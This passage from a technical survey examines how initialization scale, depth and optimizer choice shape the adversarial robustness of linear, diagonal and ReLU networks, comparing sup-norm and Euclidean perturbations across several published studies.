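These are upper bounds, so a smaller one does not prove a smaller error. They are also loose at realistic sample sizes. With 1,024 training points, √n is 32, and every bound in the table for a dense teacher exceeds 1, so it gives no information about an error rate, which is at most 1. The bounds are more useful for predicting which norm should do better.

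### Experiments on synthetic data

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions with 512 features and up to 1,024 training points. They compared gradient descent on plain weights with two methods that should have an L1 bias: coordinate descent on plain weights, and gradient descent on a depth-2 diagonal network with a small α.

For each dataset, they first ran coordinate descent without perturbations for 100,000 iterations to estimate ε*. They then trained each method adversarially at radii below this value, so that a linear classifier with perfect robust training accuracy existed. They measured the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus that on 262,144 new inputs. Since nearly all runs reached 100% robust training accuracy, this gap nearly equals the robust test error.

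According to the appendix, every entry of u₊ and u₋ started at 10⁻³/√(2d), so α is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 512 features. Tsilivis and colleagues chose this small α because it puts the network far inside the rich regime. The diagonal network used a constant step size of 0.002, while the plain linear models used larger steps as the loss fell. All methods stopped at a training loss of 10⁻³ or after 200,000 iterations, whichever came first.

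With a 4-sparse teacher and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalized better than gradient descent on plain weights even in ordinary training. Their advantage grew under adversarial training with ε = ε*/4, as the bounds predict.

With a dense teacher and dense inputs, the three methods generalized about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few training examples, gradient descent on plain weights fell more than 20 percentage points behind the other two. This was more surprising, because the bounds had predicted similar robust performance for both norms. They underestimated the benefit of a small L1 norm in this setting.

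The mismatch may arise partly because the experiment does not satisfy the assumptions of the bounds. Gaussian inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the teacher's boundary, so even the teacher is not fully robust. Its score on a new input is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w*‖₂, and a perturbation of radius ε can shift that score by up to ε‖w*‖₁. For a dense Gaussian teacher with 512 features, ‖w*‖₁ is about 18 times ‖w*‖₂. An attack of radius 0.05 would therefore flip the teacher's prediction on about 63% of new inputs, compared with 8% for a teacher with four equal weights.

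The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training also changes both the training method and the test. Tsilivis and colleagues evaluated each classifier at the radius used in its training, so ordinarily trained classifiers were tested on clean inputs and adversarially trained ones on perturbed inputs. By the invariance argument, the diagonal network should reach nearly the same classifier in both cases. Much of the change in its measured performance may therefore come from the stronger test rather than a different solution. The experiment shows that an L1 bias helps against sup-norm attacks, but not how much of this benefit ordinary training would already provide.

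Further experiments varied the sparsity of the teacher and inputs and averaged the difference between gradient descent and coordinate descent over training sets of 64 to 1,024 points. The advantage of coordinate descent grew as ε rose from 0 to ε*/4. It must shrink again before ε reaches ε*, where the two methods coincide. With a dense teacher and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent did no better than gradient descent even under perturbations, as the bounds had suggested.

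A small L1 norm also reduced accuracy on clean data. When both the teacher and the inputs were dense and the training radius was ε*/2, coordinate descent was more robust than gradient descent but less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

### Optimizers on handwritten digits

Tsilivis and colleagues then compared gradient descent with sign descent for training nonlinear networks on MNIST. They could no longer compute the worst perturbation exactly for these networks, so they approximated it with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to raise the loss while keeping the perturbation within the radius.

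The experiments on the digits 2 and 7 used networks with one hidden layer and rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs. In ordinary training, gradient descent and sign descent differed little in test accuracy. In adversarial training with ε = 0.2, both optimizers reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test images, averaged over three random seeds. Gradient descent, but not sign descent, also showed robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy declines late in training while robust training accuracy continues to improve.

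In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the order was reversed, and gradient descent generalized better than sign descent. The difference was largest with few training images and large perturbations. As in the linear experiments, implicit bias mattered more when the task was harder, but the better optimizer depended on the architecture.

Neither result follows from the theory of linear models, in which sign descent tends to reduce sup-norm robustness. In the small ReLU networks, sign descent was the more robust choice. Its bias in such networks was only conjectured at the time, but Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues later proved in *Flavors of Margin* (2024) that, for ordinary training with infinitely small steps, sign descent and related methods lead to KKT points of their own margin problems. The proof covers which parameters these methods find, but it does not establish which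 network is more robust to changes in its input.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained diagonal linear networks at several values of α or D and measured their robustness to sup-norm perturbations. The closest studies concern nonlinear networks. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) compares initialization methods under attack. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses initialization scale, but for perturbations orthogonal to the subspace containing the training data.

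The synthetic experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues come closest for diagonal networks, although they use only one α and depth 2. A diagonal network with a very large α behaves like a linear model with plain weights, so their two gradient-descent models approximate the two ends of the range of α at depth 2, apart from differences in step size. The large gap between them on dense data fits the predicted effect of α, but the experiments do not show how robustness changes at moderate values of α, or whether greater depth helps or hurts on unseen data.

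## Initialization scale, depth and robustness in nonlinear networks

*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) recounts that the overall scale of the initial weights and the relative scale of the layers can also move nonlinear networks between the kernel regime and the rich regime. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) instead controls the regime through the scale of the network's output, in two-layer networks on synthetic data and in deep networks on images.

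Several studies find that nonlinear networks are fragile when they stay close to their random initialization. But most measure Euclidean perturbations, and they attribute the fragility to a different cause than the one in diagonal networks. None isolates the effect of a smaller L1 norm.

### What replaces the L1 norm of w

A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. If a perturbation of radius ε cannot leave the region that contains x, the lowest score it can cause is

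y f(x) − ε‖∇f(x)‖₁,

where f(x) is the score and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to the input. The L1 norm of this gradient plays the role of ‖w‖₁, but it changes from region to region, and a larger perturbation can cross into a region with a steeper gradient. No single vector w, and so no single norm of w, determines the sup-norm margin.

The parameter norm doesn't determine robustness to sup-norm perturbations either. Take a two-layer network whose hidden neurons have incoming weight vectors w_j and outgoing weights a_j. Rescaling a_j and w_j in opposite directions leaves the function unchanged, and the smallest sum of squares this can give for a neuron is 2|a_j|‖w_j‖₂. A small parameter norm therefore favours few neurons, but not few input features. With the same a_j, this smallest sum is the same for a neuron with a weight of 1 on one feature and a neuron with a weight of 0.1 on each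 of a hundred features. Their incoming weights have L1 norms of 1 and 10, so a sup-norm attack can move the second neuron's input ten times as far.

The earlier symmetry argument for fully connected linear networks concerns only the first layer, so it still applies when nonlinear layers follow. With Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent, no initialization scale or depth can give such a network a built-in bias toward the original feature axes. The data can still produce such a bias. If the labels depend on a few features, a network in the rich regime may concentrate its first-layer weights on them, which would reduce the L1 norm of its gradient.

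### Fragility inherited from the random start

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) study regression with Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and a quadratic target function. They measure robustness by the average of ‖∇f(x)‖₂² over the inputs, which reflects sensitivity to small Euclidean perturbations. They find that training in the kernel regime can make a network less robust when the random initialization has an unsuitable scale. Training the linearized network adds a correction to its initial random function, but this correction need not remove the initial function's sensitivity to perturbations.

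The same effect occurs in a plain linear model. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the training point x, so any component of the initial weights orthogonal to x remains. In the running example with regression target 1, starting from zero gives a solution with an L1 norm of 5.5. Starting from independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.1 gives an average final L1 norm of about 9.4, and with standard deviation 1 it is about 80. All of these solutions fit the training point exactly.

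A diagonal network's starting predictor is zero, so it has no such leftover. Dohmatob and Bietti's result agrees with the diagonal theory that a large initialization can harm robustness, but in a diagonal network the harm comes from the bias towards the solution with the smallest L2 norm.

They also find a tradeoff between test error and sensitivity that does not depend on the initialization. For a fully trained network with quadratic activations, the normalized test error and the normalized squared gradient add up to 1 in the limit of many features. If the target function depends equally on all directions and the network has half as many neurons as input features, both equal 0.5, and the network is less sensitive than the target only because it fails to learn half of it.

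Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove a stronger result for classification. They study two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons and inputs of Euclidean length 1. The incoming weights are initialized as standard Gaussians, and each neuron's weight vector may move by at most a constant times 1/√m. For any given input, with high probability over the initialization, moving the input by one gradient step of Euclidean length of order 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in this region. Up to logarithmic factors in the radius, the robust test error is at least 90%.

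In the proof, the score is of order 1, while its input gradient has length of order √d because the gradient still consists mostly of the random starting weights. The gradient changes little over a distance of about 1/√d, so moving the input that far against the gradient is enough to change the sign of the score. The result holds for any training algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay in the region.

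It also implies sup-norm fragility, since a perturbation's sup norm is never larger than its Euclidean length. If the gradient is spread evenly over the features, the attack changes each coordinate by only about 1/d, whereas a typical input coordinate has size 1/√d. A dense gradient thus makes the network vulnerable to small sup-norm perturbations here too, but the density comes from the random initialization and not from an implicit bias towards a small L2 norm.

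The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is close to 1, both bounds can hold only when d, the number of features, exceeds about three million, so the experiments are important for smaller inputs. Wang and colleagues observed a sharp drop in robust accuracy at perturbations of order 1/√d, and higher robust accuracy when they let the weights move further from their initial values. The higher accuracy is in the direction expected from diagonal networks, but it could come from learning better features or from losing the random ones.

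### Euclidean measures can reverse the ranking

Robustness to Euclidean perturbations is a poor substitute for sup-norm robustness when the question is whether sparse weights help. In the running example, both max-margin classifiers give the training point a score of 1, and a perturbation of radius 0.1 changes that score as follows:

| Perturbation of radius 0.1 | L2 max-margin classifier | L1 max-margin classifier |
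|---|---|---|
| Worst sup-norm perturbation | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Worst Euclidean perturbation | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| Random Euclidean perturbation, average | 0.0056 | 0.0079 |

The L1 classifier is 5.5 times as robust under the first measure but about 30% less robust under the other two. Someone who trained diagonal networks and measured only Euclidean robustness would therefore conclude that a smaller α reduces robustness in this example. Results such as Dohmatob and Bietti's cannot confirm or refute the L1 mechanism.

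The same problem affects the main theoretical study of depth. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, measure how much a random perturbation, drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball, changes the output of a deep ReLU network on average. They derive upper bounds in the kernel regime for networks with L layers, width m, d inputs and o outputs. Under He initialization, which gives hidden weights a variance of 2/m, the bound per unit of radius is

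√(L³m/d) exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

up to a constant factor. Greater depth increases the first term, while greater width first increases it and then makes it vanish. For 10 layers, 784 inputs and 10 outputs, widening the network from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons per layer lowers the bound from about 13 to 0.12.

LeCun initialization uses half the variance of He initialization, which multiplies the bound by 2^(−(L−2)/2), so Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness in this case. Going from 2 to 10 layers makes this factor 16 times smaller. But a ReLU network without intercepts scales with the weights of each layer, so at initialization a LeCun network computes the same function as a He network multiplied by a small constant, and both have the same decision boundary. Under their measure, a smaller output counts as greater stability, even if no input becomes harder to misclassify.

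Outside the kernel regime, their bounds cover only the early training of two-layer networks. In this setting, greater width improves average robustness, and the initialization affects how fast robustness changes. The bounds do not show whether depth helps once a nonlinear network learns features.

Experiments with adversarial training offer some evidence on depth. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares two wide residual networks that take about the same time to train on CIFAR-10, one with 46 layers and a width factor of 15, the other with 28 layers and a width factor of 20. The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 percentage points higher without additional training data and 0.66 points higher with it. The deeper network may be better at fitting the perturbed images, so the comparison does not test whether depth changes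 the implicit bias of ordinary training.

### When a small start selects the less robust features

Small initial weights keep a network from inheriting a fragile random function, but they do not guarantee a robust solution. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) studies data with K clusters whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. Each of the two classes contains several clusters. When a two-layer network starts with very small weights, its neurons first rotate while their weights remain tiny, and then grow. The directions they reach in the first phase largely determine the final classifier.

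In a ReLU network, all clusters of a class that activate a neuron influence its direction equally, so it turns towards the average of their centres. Min and Vidal modify the activation by raising the ReLU output to a power p and dividing by ‖w_j‖^(p−1). With p = 3, clusters closer to a neuron's direction influence it more, so different neurons specialize in different clusters. Both networks classify clean data well, but a Euclidean perturbation of about 1/√K makes the ReLU network misclassify, while the modified network withstands perturbations up to about 0.71 for any K.

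The parameter norm helps explain the difference, because the activation function changes which solution has the smaller norm. Suppose one class has six clusters, the other has four, and the network must give every cluster centre a score of 1 or −1. With ordinary ReLUs, two neurons aligned with the class averages need a squared parameter norm of 2(√6 + √4), or about 8.9, while ten neurons, one per cluster, need 20 in total. With p = 3, a neuron aligned with a class average responds much more weakly to each cluster, so the two-neuron solution needs 2(6^1.5 + 4^1.5), or about 45, while the ten-neuron solution still needs 20.

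In these networks, sup-norm robustness also depends on where the cluster centres lie relative to the feature axes. For the same ten clusters without noise, the largest perturbations that leave every centre in its class are:

| Perturbation and position of the centres | ReLU neurons on class averages | One neuron per cluster, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, any position | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Sup norm, centres on feature axes | 0.10 | 0.36 |
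| Sup norm, random directions in 1,000 dimensions | about 0.013 | about 0.028 |

Rotating the data does not change either classifier's robustness to Euclidean perturbations but reduces its sup-norm robustness by a factor of 8 to 13. A diagonal network has fixed axes along which its weights can become sparse. These nonlinear networks instead learn directions from the data, and a small sup-norm perturbation may move an input far along them.

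In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal prove the robustness of the two idealized classifiers but only conjecture that training finds them. Simulations with 1,000 features, ten clusters and starting weights of size 10⁻⁷ support the conjecture. Their 2025 follow-up, cited in later work, proves that gradient flow learns the robust classifier on such clustered data when the network uses the modified activation.

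They also attacked networks trained to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, this time with sup-norm perturbations. Robust accuracy increased with p. The experiment used a standard initialization and the Adam optimizer and varied only the activation function, so it shows that the architecture affects sup-norm robustness but provides no evidence about initialization scale. The MNIST experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues also provide no evidence about initialization scale, because they varied only the optimizer.

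Changing the initialization may not make ordinary ReLU networks robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) considers data points that are nearly at right angles to each other. If gradient flow drives the loss of a two-layer network to zero from any initialization, very small perturbations can flip its output on every training point, although much more robust two-layer networks exist. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies similar clustered data and attributes the fragility to gradient descent's tendency to average features. The late limit of a depth-2 diagonal network is also independent of α, but that limit is the most robust classifier.

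### Slow convergence even when the limit is robust

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, examine a case where the final solution has the largest possible margin. Their network has one input and two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

and must separate the points −1 and +1. The best decision threshold is 0, which gives a margin of 1. Gradient descent on the exponential loss approaches this threshold, but for almost every start that already classifies both points correctly, the shortfall in the margin after t steps is of order 1/ln t.

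After an initial phase, each neuron responds to only one of the points. The threshold is then

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Each step changes a neuron's weight and intercept by the same magnitude, so w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ stay constant. The numerator converges to half the sum of these two constants, while the denominator grows like ln t. The initial imbalance between the neurons therefore persists, and only the growth of the weights reduces its effect. Scaling all initial parameters by a constant scales the final numerator by the same constant, so a smaller initialization also reduces the eventual shortfall.

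In 2,368 of the 10,000 trials that Smorodinsky and colleagues ran with He initialization, the network learned to classify both points. Their formula implies that the numerator ends at 1 or more in about 10% of these successful runs. With a numerator of 1, getting within 1% of the best margin requires a denominator of 100, which takes on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

The practical loss can still be modest. For a typical range of starting weights, the threshold provably remains at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) away from zero after t steps, where η is the step size. After a million steps with η = 0.3, the guaranteed shortfall is only about 1%. The result shows that slow convergence also occurs in a nonlinear network, but it cannot be used to test the L1 mechanism, because sup-norm and Euclidean perturbations are identical when there is only one input.

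### Experiments on trained networks under attack

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* reports the largest effect of initialization on robustness. It compares networks trained on MNIST with orthogonal, uniform, Kaiming (He) and Xavier initialization under projected gradient descent attacks. Clean accuracy was similar, but at an attack radius of 0.1, accuracy under attack differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst methods. The description of the attack does not name the norm. The four methods also differ in more than scale, so the gap cannot be attributed to scale alone.

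The main experiments in that study do vary the initialization scale, but in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using their connections. The attacks added or removed edges instead of changing features within a sup-norm bound. On two citation datasets, a larger variance of the initial weights made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 percentage points when the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the edges.

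The accompanying theory bounds the effect of a Euclidean perturbation on an ordinary deep network by a product over its layers. Each factor contains the norm of the initial weights multiplied by 2^t after t epochs. After the 300 epochs used for the graph networks, this multiplier would be about 10⁹⁰. A sharper version of the bound grows more slowly when the learning rate is small, but both versions only limit how large the weights can become and don't describe which solution training selects.

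The graph networks' accuracy under attack rose and then fell late in training, while their clean accuracy levelled off. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) found that networks trained on images instead became more robust late in training, under sup-norm attacks with radii from 0.03 to 0.20. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 started to become robust after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack was almost equal to its clean accuracy. A four-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST images also became robust only after about 10,000 steps.

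Humayun and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with initial weights eight times as large. Clean and robust test accuracy both rose long after the network had fitted the training data, and robustness increased in repeated bursts. This resembles the late gain that diagonal networks should show when they start with large weights and later leave the kernel regime. However, robustness also rose late at standard initialization, with and without weight decay, so the delay does not require unusually large initial weights.

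They explain it by tracking the boundaries between the network's linear regions. Late in training, these boundaries move away from the data points and gather near the decision boundary. The network then behaves linearly over a larger area around each point, which prevents small perturbations from reaching a steeper region. A diagonal network gains robustness when the L1 norm of its gradient becomes small relative to the score, and this explanation does not show that the same happens here. Gradient-based attacks can also fail when the loss becomes so low that its gradient rounds to zero, which may account for part of the measured rise.
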